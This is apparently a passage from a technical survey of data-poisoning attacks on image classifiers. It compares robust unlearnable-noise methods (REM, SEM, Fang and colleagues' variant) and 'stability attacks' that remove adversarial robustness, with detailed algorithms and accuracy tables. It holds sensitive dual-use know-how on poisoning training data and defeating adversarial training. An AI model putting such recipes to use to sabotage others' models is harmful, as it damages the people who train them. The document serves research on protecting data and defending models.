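2. Draw five transformations and apply each to the noisy images. Attack each result with ten steps of PGD, which raise the surrogate's loss within 4/255.
3. Hold the five attacks fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise under each, and average the gradients.
4. Move every pixel of the noise by 1.6/255 against the sign of the average gradient, and clip it to the budget. Go back to step 2 until the noise has moved ten times.
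5. Draw one more transformation, attack the transformed noisy images again, and update the surrogate's parameters to lower its loss on the attacked images.

After training the surrogate for 5,000 batches, the poisoner freezes it and solves the same inner problem for each image to get the noise for publication.

Step 3 avoids a technical difficulty. The poisoner needs the gradient of a maximum, but the maximum has no formula to differentiate, and the perturbation that attains it changes whenever the noise changes. Fu and colleagues find an approximate maximizer $\eta^*$ with PGD and then treat it as a constant:

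$$\nabla_\delta\ \max_{\eta}L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+\eta),y\big)\ \approx\ \nabla_\delta\, L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+\eta^*),y\big).$$

Danskin's theorem shows that this is exact when the loss is smooth and $\eta^*$ is the only maximizer. The set of allowed attacks doesn't depend on the noise, so a slight shift of the best attack has no first-order effect on the loss. PGD only approximates the maximizer, so the gradient is approximate too.

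The nested loops require a lot of computation. Each update to the noise takes 55 forward and backward passes, eleven for each of the five transformations (ten attack steps and one gradient). Ten updates take 550 passes, and updating the surrogate adds eleven. With the same schedule, ordinary error-minimizing noise needs eleven passes, about one fiftieth as many. The measured times agree fairly well with this count. Fu and colleagues report that, on a single V100 GPU, generating noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours with REM and 0.4 hours with the ordinary method. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, REM took 51.2 hours on four V100s. Later methods are several times faster than REM.

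Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the published objective does not match the published code. They read the objective as training the surrogate on unattacked noisy images, which would make it no more robust than the surrogate for ordinary error-minimizing noise, while the code attacks the images before each update. This reading seems mistaken. The outer minimization applies to the loss after the inner maximization, so lowering that loss means training on attacked images. The algorithm printed in Fu and colleagues' paper also includes this attack.

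When Fang and colleagues removed the attack in step 5 but kept those in step 2, a victim trained at radius 4/255 reached 88.70% accuracy, compared with 48.16% for the full algorithm and 89.51% on clean data. At this radius, therefore, making noise against simulated attacks barely lowered the victim's accuracy unless the surrogate also trained on attacked images.

### Surrogate radius against victim radius

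Fu and colleagues generated REM noise using surrogates trained at five adversarial radii, then trained ResNet-18 victims at five radii on each poisoned dataset. They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image, with a poison budget of 8/255 throughout. The table gives the victims' accuracy on clean test images, in percent. A surrogate radius of 0 means standard training.

| Victim's radius | Clean data | Surrogate at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
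|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 15.18 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 27.20 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 75.42 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 88.08 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 89.15 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

Noise generated with a surrogate adversarially trained at radius 1/255 reduces a standard victim's accuracy to 13.05%, but a victim adversarially trained at 4/255 still reaches 86.34%, about three points below its accuracy with clean training data. Raising the surrogate's radius to 4/255 lowers the robust victim's accuracy to 48.16%, while the standard victim's rises to 27.09%. The larger radius is the better choice for a poisoner who doesn't know how the victim trains, because a ten-class classifier with 27% accuracy is still useless.

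The victim's accuracy depends mostly on how far its radius exceeds the surrogate's. When the excess is 1/255, accuracy is between 27% and 48%. At 2/255, it is 75.42%, 73.08% or 75.14%, depending on the surrogate, and at 3/255 or more the noise has almost no effect.

The small budget is part of the reason. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 16/255. Victims then reached 21% to 47% accuracy at an excess of 2/255, and 46% to 63% at an excess of 4/255. With a surrogate at 8/255, a victim at the same radius reached 36.37%, compared with 84.79% on clean data. However, the noise is twice as large and so easier to see.

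Fu and colleagues recommend a surrogate radius of half the poison budget because it gives consistent protection against victims with different radii. Their CIFAR-10 table supports a slightly smaller radius. Noise from the surrogate at 3/255 did more damage than noise from the one at 4/255 in every row, although the difference in the last row is less than a point. The same is true of the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate at 4/255 did clearly better against the most robust victim and slightly worse against the others.

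The next table gives the two extreme victims for all three datasets.

| Dataset and victim's radius | Clean data | Surrogate at 1/255 | Surrogate at 3/255 | Surrogate at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 94.66 | 13.05 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 89.51 | 86.34 | 47.51 | 48.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 0 | 76.27 | 3.72 | 8.31 | 10.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 64.50 | 61.70 | 41.43 | 27.10 |
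| ImageNet subset, 0 | 80.66 | 4.52 | 8.88 | 13.74 |
| ImageNet subset, 4/255 | 66.62 | 59.32 | 41.52 | 41.66 |

A more robust surrogate weakens the noise against standard victims on each dataset. When Zhu and colleagues retested the method in 2026, they found this effect on CIFAR-100, where a standard victim scored 7.52% under REM and 2.09% under ordinary error-minimizing noise. They did not find it on CIFAR-10, where the scores were 22.94% and 24.17%.

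### Victims with a larger radius

Fu and colleagues used a noise budget of 8/255 and tested victims at adversarial training radii up to 4/255, the largest radius used to train any of their surrogates. Whoever trains the victim can use a larger radius, and chooses it after the poisoner has published the noise. Zhu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 victims at radii up to 8/255 on noise with the same budget.

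| Victim's radius | Clean data | Ordinary error-minimizing noise | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 22.94 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 52.81 | 30.64 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 84.29 | 39.45 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.42 | 81.91 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 85.99 |

REM loses most of its effect as the victim's radius increases from 4/255 to 6/255. Zhu and colleagues conclude that REM works only when this radius is less than half the poison budget. That condition is slightly too strict, because at exactly half the budget, the victim still scored 50 points below its accuracy on clean data.

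The best accuracy that a victim could reach at any of these radii was 85.99% under REM and 85.42% under ordinary noise. In this test, REM raised the radius that the victim needs but didn't lower the best accuracy the victim could reach. The higher radius matters if the victim doesn't suspect the data or has no clean images for comparing radii. In Fu and colleagues' own experiments, a victim training at 4/255 reached 88.62% under ordinary noise, so having to train at 8/255 instead would lower that victim's accuracy by two or three points.

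In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use REM to represent noise built for robustness and write that it defeated adversarial training. That held at the radii in the original experiment, but the retest shows that a victim can undo the effect by doubling its radius from 4/255 to 8/255.

Fu and colleagues reported only natural accuracy for these experiments, not robust accuracy. ADVIN reduced robust accuracy almost to zero while leaving natural accuracy above 50%, so a victim that trains at 6/255 and recovers most of its natural accuracy may still have lost much of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

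A victim can also measure perturbations differently from the surrogate. Fu and colleagues trained victims that limit the Euclidean length of the attack instead of its largest entry, using data with noise whose budget they give as 16/255. With a limit of 50/255, the victim reached 32.90% accuracy, compared with 92.66% when trained on clean data. With a limit of 100/255, it reached 62.76%, compared with 89.91%. They count this as effective protection, but 62.76% is much higher than the accuracy of any victim that limited the largest entry and trained on noise of the same budget from a surrogate at 8/255. Those victims reached at most 36.37%, even at a radius of 8/255, which also lowers accuracy more on clean data. An attack of length 100/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each number by less than 2/255. But the Euclidean limit also lets the attack concentrate on a few pixels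 and change them by more than the surrogate's simulated attacks ever could.

### Averaging over transformations

Without the random transformations, the algorithm loses its advantage. The table gives the percentage accuracy of victims trained at radius 2/255. In the row for a surrogate with standard training, the noise without averaging is ordinary error-minimizing noise.

| Surrogate's radius | CIFAR-10, no averaging | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-100, no averaging | CIFAR-100, averaging |
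|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.43 | 75.42 | 68.49 | 52.46 |
| 2/255 | 91.69 | 25.41 | 68.85 | 7.03 |
| 4/255 | 91.76 | 30.69 | 69.98 | 14.15 |

On clean data these victims score 92.37% and 68.91%. Without averaging, noise from a robust surrogate had practically no effect on either dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than ordinary noise. On CIFAR-10, averaging didn't help a standard surrogate either. The poisoner needs both a robust surrogate and averaging, so Fu and colleagues are right to treat the averaging as part of the method.

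The noise without averaging still works against standard victims. Made with a surrogate at 4/255, it held a standard CIFAR-10 victim to 18.55% accuracy, compared with 27.09% with averaging. All of the victims crop and flip their images, so random transformations disable this noise only when combined with adversarial training. Shifting the noise by a few pixels may weaken it enough for an attack of 2/255 to remove the rest. Fu and colleagues didn't train a robust victim without augmentation, which would test this.

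Averaging also helps explain why, in the earlier comparison of standard surrogates, error-minimizing noise failed against a victim at 1/255 on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10. With a surrogate radius of 0, REM's objective is the ordinary objective plus averaging. The resulting noise held the accuracy of a victim at 1/255 to 9.45% on CIFAR-100 and 12.80% on the ImageNet subset, compared with 71.47% and 74.88% for ordinary noise. Ordinary noise apparently failed on these datasets because it was sensitive to small shifts. When averaging corrects this, a surrogate with standard training can produce noise that works against a victim at 1/255. Against a victim at 4/255, this noise also failed on all three datasets.

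### Other architectures

All the results so far use a ResNet-18 surrogate, and most of the victims are also ResNet-18s. Fu and colleagues also tested noise from this surrogate on victims with four other architectures, and Fang and colleagues made REM with three other surrogates. The surrogates and victims in the table were all trained on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 victim | ResNet-18 victim | ResNet-50 victim | DenseNet-121 victim | Wide ResNet victim |
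|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 87.51 | 89.51 | 89.79 | 83.27 | 91.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 65.23 | 48.16 | 40.65 | 81.48 | 48.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.88 | 44.27 | 37.79 | 82.01 | 42.09 |
| VGG-16 | 73.60 | 74.73 | 74.16 | 77.63 | 74.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.30 | 69.62 | 66.42 | 60.51 | 72.09 |

The noise transfers well within the ResNet family and less well to VGG-16. DenseNet-121 lost less than two percentage points of accuracy under noise from the ResNet-18 surrogate. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the network itself, since it also generalizes worse than the others after adversarial training on clean data. However, noise from a DenseNet-121 surrogate reduced its accuracy to 60.51%, so it isn't immune. It may rely on different patterns from those a robust ResNet-18 reinforces.

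Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's does not always make the poison stronger, though. The VGG-16 victim lost the least accuracy under noise from a VGG-16 surrogate and the most under noise from a ResNet-50. With Fowl and colleagues' poisons, a poor choice of surrogate weakened the attack by ten or fifteen points but still left every standard victim useless. When the surrogate and victim are both robust, the choice of surrogate can determine whether the poison works.

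Some of these figures also vary considerably between runs. When Fang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with three random seeds, the DenseNet-121 victim scored 64.65%, 68.01% and 82.38%. VGG-16 ranged from 49.45% to 65.23%, while ResNet-18 stayed between 42.31% and 48.16%. The original DenseNet-121 result on CIFAR-10 may therefore be largely due to an unlucky run. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 scored between 54.62% and 56.63% across all three seeds, slightly above its 53.73% on clean data, so its resistance there is consistent.

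### When some of the data is clean

Fu and colleagues also protected only part of CIFAR-10, using noise from a surrogate at 4/255. For each protected fraction, they trained one victim on the whole mixed set and another on the clean part alone. If the protected images are useless for training, the two victims should score the same.

| Share protected | Victim at 2/255, clean part | Victim at 2/255, mixed set | Victim at 4/255, clean part | Victim at 4/255, mixed set |
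|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.30 | 92.36 | 88.17 | 89.60 |
| 40% | 90.31 | 90.22 | 86.76 | 89.34 |
| 60% | 88.65 | 88.45 | 85.07 | 89.61 |
| 80% | 83.37 | 82.98 | 79.41 | 88.09 |
| 100% | n/a | 30.69 | n/a | 48.16 |

The protection works against a victim at 2/255. With 80% of the images protected, the victim scores 82.98% when trained on the mixed set and 83.37% when trained on the clean part alone, so the protected images add nothing. At 4/255, the victim scores 88.09% with the mixed set and 79.41% with the clean part, so it is learning from the protected images. Its mixed-set score is within 1.5 points of the 89.51% it would reach with no images protected. Fang and colleagues reran this test and got nearly the same result, 87.17% with the mixed set.

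The same victim reached only 48.16% when the whole dataset was protected, so leaving a fifth of the data clean makes a very large difference. This is probably because the clean images lack the noise's pattern, so the victim must learn what the classes look like to classify them, and can then recognize the same content in the protected images. At 2/255 this doesn't seem to happen, perhaps because the noise still keeps the adversarial loss on the protected images so low that they contribute little to training.

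The results at a budget of 16/255 follow the same proportions. With a surrogate at 8/255 and 80% of the images protected, a victim at 4/255 scored 79.00% when trained on the mixed set and 79.41% when trained on only the clean part. A victim at 8/255 scored 80.05% and 73.21%, respectively. The limit is tighter on CIFAR-100, where protected images with a budget of 8/255 already raised the score by more than four points for a victim at 2/255 and by about eighteen for one at 4/255.

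Fu and colleagues conclude that the poison budget has to be relatively large compared with the victim's radius. On CIFAR-10, noise at twice that radius does severe damage when it covers the whole dataset. When only some images are protected, as is always the case for someone who protects only their own photographs, keeping those images useless took noise at about four times the radius.

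## Separating the surrogate's robustness from the noise's

Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) uses simulated attacks in two places. The surrogate trains on attacked images, and the poisoner adjusts the noise to keep the surrogate's loss low under attack. Fu and colleagues introduced both at once, so their results don't show which one makes the noise work against a robust victim. Two groups have since tested the two uses separately. Both concluded that the surrogate has to train on attacked images, but that the poisoner does better without attacks when making the noise.

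### Removing one attack at a time

In *Stable Unlearnable Example*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from REM with a poison budget of 8/255 and a surrogate radius of 4/255. They removed the attacks from one part of the algorithm at a time, then trained ResNet-18 victims at radius 4/255 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of victim trained on clean images scores 89.51%.

| Surrogate trains on attacked images | Noise made against | Victim's accuracy (%) | Generation time |
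|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Attacks (REM) | 46.72 | 22 hours |
| No | Attacks | 88.28 | 15 hours |
| Yes | Nothing | 37.90 | 6 hours |
| Yes | Random perturbations | 30.26 | 6 hours |

The poison had almost no effect when the surrogate was trained without attacks. When the attacks were left out of the noise-making instead, the poison was about nine points stronger than REM and took about a quarter of the time to generate. The nine-point difference is probably not chance, because Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, and when Fang and colleagues ran REM with three seeds, the same kind of victim never scored below 42.31%.

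The 88.28% is close to the result in the previous section that Fang and colleagues got when they removed attacks from the surrogate's training only. Their results at smaller radii suggest that using attacks to make the noise weakens it there too. Noise made with attacks but without a robust surrogate left victims trained at radii of 1/255 and 2/255 with 37.42% and 80.46% accuracy, while ordinary error-minimizing noise left them with 22.08% and 71.43%.

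It makes sense that the attacks are unnecessary when making the noise. A robust surrogate's loss changes little within its training radius, so noise that lowers the loss at the published image also lowers it at nearby points. For a linear surrogate with fixed weights, the best noise is the same with or without the attack, as the previous section showed. Neither point explains why the attacks make the noise worse.

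Liu and colleagues conclude that "solely the surrogate model's robustness contributes to the performance." Their table supports the narrower claim that adversarial attacks are needed to train the surrogate but not to make the noise. How the poisoner makes the noise still matters, since random perturbations improved the noise by more than seven points. A robust surrogate also isn't sufficient by itself, because Fu and colleagues found that REM without averaging over random crops and flips had practically no effect on robust victims.

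### A correlation with two possible readings

Liu and colleagues also looked for a correlation between robustness and protection, which they define as one minus the victim's accuracy. They saved the surrogate and the noise at various points during a REM run and gave each a robustness score:

$$R_{\text{surrogate}}=-\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r_s}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+\eta),y\big),$$

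$$R_{\text{noise}}=-\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r_s}\ \min_{\theta}\,L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+\eta),y\big).$$

The surrogate's robustness is scored by holding the saved network fixed and making new noise for it, and the noise's robustness by holding the saved noise fixed and training a new network on it. In both cases, a lower loss under attack gives a higher score. The reported Pearson correlation with protection was 0.96 for the surrogate's robustness and −0.59 for the noise's. Two rank correlations had the same signs.

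Fu and colleagues argue that REM's noise protects images by keeping the adversarial training loss low. A negative correlation for the noise would count against this explanation, because it would mean that noise that kept the loss lower protected images less.

However, the paper's appendix swaps the procedures for calculating the two scores and omits the minus sign from both. If Liu and colleagues ran the procedures as printed, the correlations keep their signs but their magnitudes are swapped, giving 0.59 for the surrogate and −0.96 for the noise. If only one of these errors affected the calculation, both signs would reverse.

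Even with the right labels, the correlation would be weak evidence of causation. The saved networks come from different stages of training, so anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with protection. Liu and colleagues found separately that training the surrogate for longer, up to 5,000 steps, makes the noise more effective. The ablation is much better evidence because it changes the algorithm directly.

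### Random perturbations instead of attacks

Liu and colleagues call their replacement stable error-minimizing noise, or SEM. The surrogate trains on attacked images as before, but the poisoner makes the noise against random perturbations:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim U(-r_s,r_s)}\ L\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+\zeta),\,y\big).$$

Here $\zeta$ adds an independent random amount between $-r_s$ and $r_s$ to every pixel value. For each batch, the algorithm draws several random transformations and perturbations, averages the gradients and adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss. It then attacks the noisy images with PGD and updates the surrogate on the result. After training, the poisoner uses random perturbations again to make the noise it will publish.

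An attack and a random perturbation penalize different things. For a smooth loss and a small radius, an attack raises the loss by about $r_s\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so it penalizes noise that leaves the loss steep. The first-order effects of a random perturbation cancel on average, leaving an increase of about

$$\frac{r_s^2}{6}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_j^2},$$

which penalizes noise that leaves the image in a narrow dip of the loss.

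Liu and colleagues suspect that REM's noise overfits to a set of attacks with little variety. The poisoner can adapt the noise to each attack while making it, but the noise is fixed by the time a victim attacks it. In a two-dimensional projection of the perturbations, the attacks from REM's training clustered together, and random perturbations overlapped more than they did with the attacks a victim produces. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the projection discards most of the information in an image-sized perturbation.

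They also tried REM with other attacks. A one-step attack gave a victim accuracy of 40.95%, which is better for the poisoner than the 48.16% from ordinary PGD. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size and is usually stronger, gave 80.87%. It isn't clear whether they changed the attack used to make the noise, the one used to train the surrogate, or both. If they changed both, the Auto-PGD result doesn't fit their account well, because a stronger attack should also produce a more robust surrogate.

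### A surrogate that guesses on clean images

Fang and colleagues also generate the noise without attacks, and they constrain what the surrogate may learn. They start from Huang and colleagues' definition, under which a network trained on unlearnable examples should do no better than random guessing on clean images. REM doesn't enforce this. Fang and colleagues tracked a REM surrogate's accuracy on clean test images and found that the surrogate learned a substantial amount about the real classes.

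Their algorithm alternates between two stages, starting from an untrained surrogate. It first takes ten PGD steps to find noise that lowers the current surrogate's loss on each image, with no simulated attack. It then attacks the noisy images and updates the surrogate with the objective

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le r_s}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i),y_i\big)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k(x_i)-\frac1K\Big)^2\Big].$$

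Here $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to class $k$ for the clean image. The added term is zero when the surrogate assigns every class the same probability. The surrogate therefore has to classify noisy images correctly under attack while assigning equal probabilities to all classes for the same images without noise, and it can do both only by relying on the noise.

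This presumably helps because optimizing noise against a surrogate that has learned the real classes can strengthen real features, which a victim might then learn. ADVIN's surrogate is trained from scratch on wrong labels, so it is also useless as an ordinary classifier.

With ten classes, the added term is at most 0.09, while a network that guesses has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30. The term may matter mainly once the noise has brought the surrogate's loss close to zero. Fang and colleagues don't report a victim's accuracy without the term, so its share of their improvement is unknown.

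The constraint also applies only to the surrogate, and a victim can learn more than the surrogate did. A poisoner can also hope to push a victim's accuracy below random guessing, as Fowl and colleagues' poisons did with standard victims. Fang and colleagues suggest that future work plant misleading high-level content.

### Accuracy of the victims

The table compares the three methods on fully poisoned CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a surrogate trained at 4/255. The victims are ResNet-18s, and the figures are their percentage accuracy on clean test images.

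| Victim's radius | Clean data | REM | SEM | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66 | 27.09 | 10.52 | 12.71 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 28.21 | 12.16 | 14.71 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 30.69 | 21.68 | 15.38 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 35.80 | 23.43 | 15.51 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |

Both newer methods did more damage than REM at every radius. On CIFAR-10, SEM reduces a standard victim's accuracy to about chance with the same surrogate radius as REM. Most of REM's weakness against standard victims on that dataset therefore came from the attacks used to generate its noise, rather than from its robust surrogate, which had seemed to be the cause. On CIFAR-100, a more robust surrogate still weakens SEM against standard victims, whose accuracy rises from 1.69% to 7.27% as the surrogate's radius increases from 0 to 4/255.

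In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues matched the surrogate's radius to the victim's, which a poisoner usually can't do. In their full results, SEM noise from a surrogate at 2/255 left a victim at 4/255 with 35.63% accuracy, while noise from a surrogate at 3/255 left it with 62.09%. If only the surrogate's robustness mattered, noise from the more robust surrogate should have lowered accuracy further. This reversal doesn't appear on CIFAR-100.

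At a victim radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27.10% under REM, 19.77% under SEM and 23.00% under Fang and colleagues' noise. The 23.00% came from an unlucky seed; two others gave 12.29% and 11.35%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the figures were 41.66%, 37.82% and 31.64%, in the same order, so SEM's advantage over REM was only about four points.

The next table shows how noise from a ResNet-18 surrogate transferred to other CIFAR-10 victims, all trained at 4/255.

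| Victim | Clean data | REM | SEM | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 44.37 | 37.78 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 31.92 | 23.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 28.89 | 19.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 81.48 | 77.85 | 72.42 |
| Wide ResNet | 91.21 | 48.39 | 31.42 | 18.67 |

Like REM, these methods have difficulty with DenseNet-121. On CIFAR-100, SEM had no effect on DenseNet-121 or on VGG-16, which scored 57.11% when trained on SEM's poisoned data and 57.14% when trained on clean data. With Fang and colleagues' noise, VGG-16 scored between 31.41% and 55.05% on CIFAR-100, depending on the seed.

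Fang and colleagues also varied the surrogate's architecture. Averaged over the same five CIFAR-10 victims, their noise lowered accuracy by 23 points more than REM did when the surrogate was a ResNet-18. The advantage was 11 points with a VGG-16 surrogate, 7 with a DenseNet-121 and only 2 with a ResNet-50. They describe the range as roughly 7 to 25 points, which leaves out the ResNet-50 result. Much of their main reported gain therefore depends on using a ResNet-18 surrogate.

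The improvements mostly disappear when only 80% of CIFAR-10 carries noise. A victim at 4/255 scored 85.19% under SEM and 84.84% under Fang and colleagues' noise, compared with 79.41% when trained on the clean 20% alone. It still learned from the protected images, though less than under REM.

A small face-recognition test by Liu and colleagues, with ten people and 1,020 training photographs, suggests that a robust surrogate isn't always necessary. At a training radius of 4/255, the victim scored 50.56% on clean data, 19.72% under ordinary error-minimizing noise, 11.48% under REM and 11.11% under SEM. The difference between REM and SEM is less than one of the 180 test photographs. Ordinary noise may have worked here because the victim had too few photographs to learn from once the noise added an easier pattern.

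### Generation cost

The table gives the reported time to generate each kind of noise, in hours.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error-minimizing noise | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| REM | 22.6 | 51.2 |
| SEM | 5.78 | 1.33 |
| Fang and colleagues | 5.6 | 11.3 |

On CIFAR-10, both newer methods are about four times as fast as REM, but still take about fourteen times as long as generating ordinary noise. Liu and colleagues used one or two RTX A5000 GPUs and the other groups used V100s, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

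SEM's ImageNet figure is hard to believe, because it is a third of the time for ordinary noise, which needs far less computation than SEM. Liu and colleagues compare it with 5.2 hours for REM, which is about a tenth of the time Fu and colleagues measured. The SEM and REM figures may both have a misplaced decimal point, since about 13 hours for SEM would be close to Fang and colleagues' 11.3 hours.

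REM takes 561 forward and backward passes for each batch, mostly for the attacks it runs while making the noise. SEM drops those attacks and computes only five gradients for each of the ten noise updates, which cuts the total to 61. This would allow a ninefold speedup, but the actual speedup is smaller, presumably because other work, such as transforming the images, also takes time.

Fang and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, needs even fewer passes, about 22, because it doesn't average over transformations. At the speed of generating ordinary noise, it should finish in under an hour, but they report 5.6 hours. Their code builds on REM's and may still include the averaging, which would explain both the longer runtime and why their noise works against robust victims when REM without averaging did not.

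### What the two studies isolate

The two groups seem to have reached their conclusion separately. Fang and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in May 2023, and neither group cites the other. They agree most strongly on the negative result, since both tested using attacks only when making the noise and found that this gave no protection at 4/255. Only Liu and colleagues tested using attacks only when training the surrogate. Fang and colleagues' method also adds the guessing constraint, so its success doesn't by itself confirm Liu and colleagues' result.

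Neither study separates the surrogate's robustness from its training data. The surrogate trains on images carrying the current noise, so changing how the noise is made also changes the surrogate. The nine-point gain from removing attacks might come from better noise for the same surrogate, from a different surrogate, or from both. Freezing one finished REM surrogate and using it to make the published noise with and without attacks could test this. Every version in the ablation probably ran for the same number of steps, which would make training length a smaller problem there.

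"Robust" also has an unusual meaning here. Fang and colleagues' surrogate resists attacks on noisy images but is meant to have learned nothing about clean ones. Fowl and colleagues' robust surrogate had learned to classify clean images, and its poisons had little effect even on standard victims at the same budget of 8/255. The attack objectives also differed, but the contrast suggests that a useful surrogate must be trained to withstand attacks on the noise itself, and that robustness on natural images is not enough.

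Later work has mostly treated SEM as a finished method. Li and colleagues and *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to keep models from learning data or to make them forget it, describe SEM as a more stable form of robust noise. In the retest by Zhu and colleagues, SEM, like REM, worked well when the victim's radius was half the poison budget. In a related approach, *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) randomly perturbs the surrogate's weights instead of the pixels while making error-minimizing noise, so that the noise also works on networks with slightly different weights. No one appears to have independently repeated the experiment in which only the surrogate trains against attacks.

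## Poisons that strengthen non-robust features in a robust victim

Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) and its successors are designed to ruin a robust victim's accuracy on ordinary images. A poisoner can instead leave that accuracy intact and remove the robustness that adversarial training should provide. Tao and colleagues did this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* with perturbations no larger than the victim's training radius. The poisoning improved their victims' accuracy on clean images but made them fail much more often under attack. ADVIN also reduced robust accuracy more than natural accuracy, but it needed a perturbation budget of 32/255.

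*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an earlier poison with a similar aim. The poison targets certified defenses, which classify many noisy copies of an image and use the votes to guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. It reduced the average guaranteed size for a chosen class by more than 30%.

Tao and colleagues call their version a stability attack. The poisoner chooses perturbations to maximize the victim's loss on new images that are themselves under attack:

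$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le r}L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta(\delta)$ are the victim's parameters after adversarial training on the poisoned images. The attack is pointless against standard victims, because their accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was already 0% after training on clean data. Tao and colleagues suggest that an organization might use the attack when it releases internal data for peer assessment but wants to stop competitors from building a robust model with it.

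### The toy model under a strengthening poison

The poisoner can't solve this problem directly, so they use a frozen surrogate. They perturb each image to lower the surrogate's loss on the true label, which makes the image a more obvious example of its class. Tao and colleagues call this a hypocritical perturbation because the features it strengthens look helpful.

In the toy model, a poisoner with a budget of 0.2 adds $0.2\cdot y$ to every feature. The robust feature's mean rises from 1 to 1.2, and the weak features' means rise from 0.1 to 0.3. A victim that trains at radius 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each mean, which restores the clean means of 1 and 0.1. The poison cancels the adversarial training, so the victim learns the same weights as a standard learner. Its natural accuracy rises from 84% to 92%, while its robust accuracy at radius 0.2 falls from 79% to 44%.

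The poisoner doesn't need to strengthen the robust feature. If that feature's mean stays at 1, the victim gives it a weight of only 0.8, and robust accuracy drops further, to 39%.

The table shows what happens at other training radii when the poisoner strengthens every feature. Robust accuracy is always at radius 0.2.

| Training radius | Weight on the robust feature | Weight on each weak feature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
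|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 90% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 91% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 92% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 91% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 84% | 79% |

In a 2021 paper, Tao and colleagues analyzed nearly the same poison and considered adversarial training successful against it, since natural accuracy recovered to 92%. They did not measure robust accuracy. Test accuracy is still the usual measure in this field, according to *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a theoretical study of adversarial training against poisoned data.

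### How far the victim must enlarge its radius

The 2022 paper proves these results for the general Gaussian model, in which the weak features have mean $\eta y$ for a small fixed $\eta$. If the poisoner shifts every feature against the label, adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon$ still produces a classifier that uses only the robust feature, provided $\eta/2 \le \varepsilon < 1/2$. If the poisoner shifts every feature towards the label, the same training produces the standard classifier. The victim needs a radius of $\varepsilon+\eta$ to remove the strengthened features, and at any smaller radius it still uses all of them. In the toy model this threshold is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

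The threshold is sharp only because all the weak features have the same strength. Natural images presumably contain features of many strengths, so increasing the victim's radius would make it lose them gradually.

For arbitrary data, Tao and colleagues prove that a radius of 2ε is enough, in a certain sense. Every point within ε of the clean image lies within 2ε of the poisoned one, so

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le2\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta+\eta),y).$$

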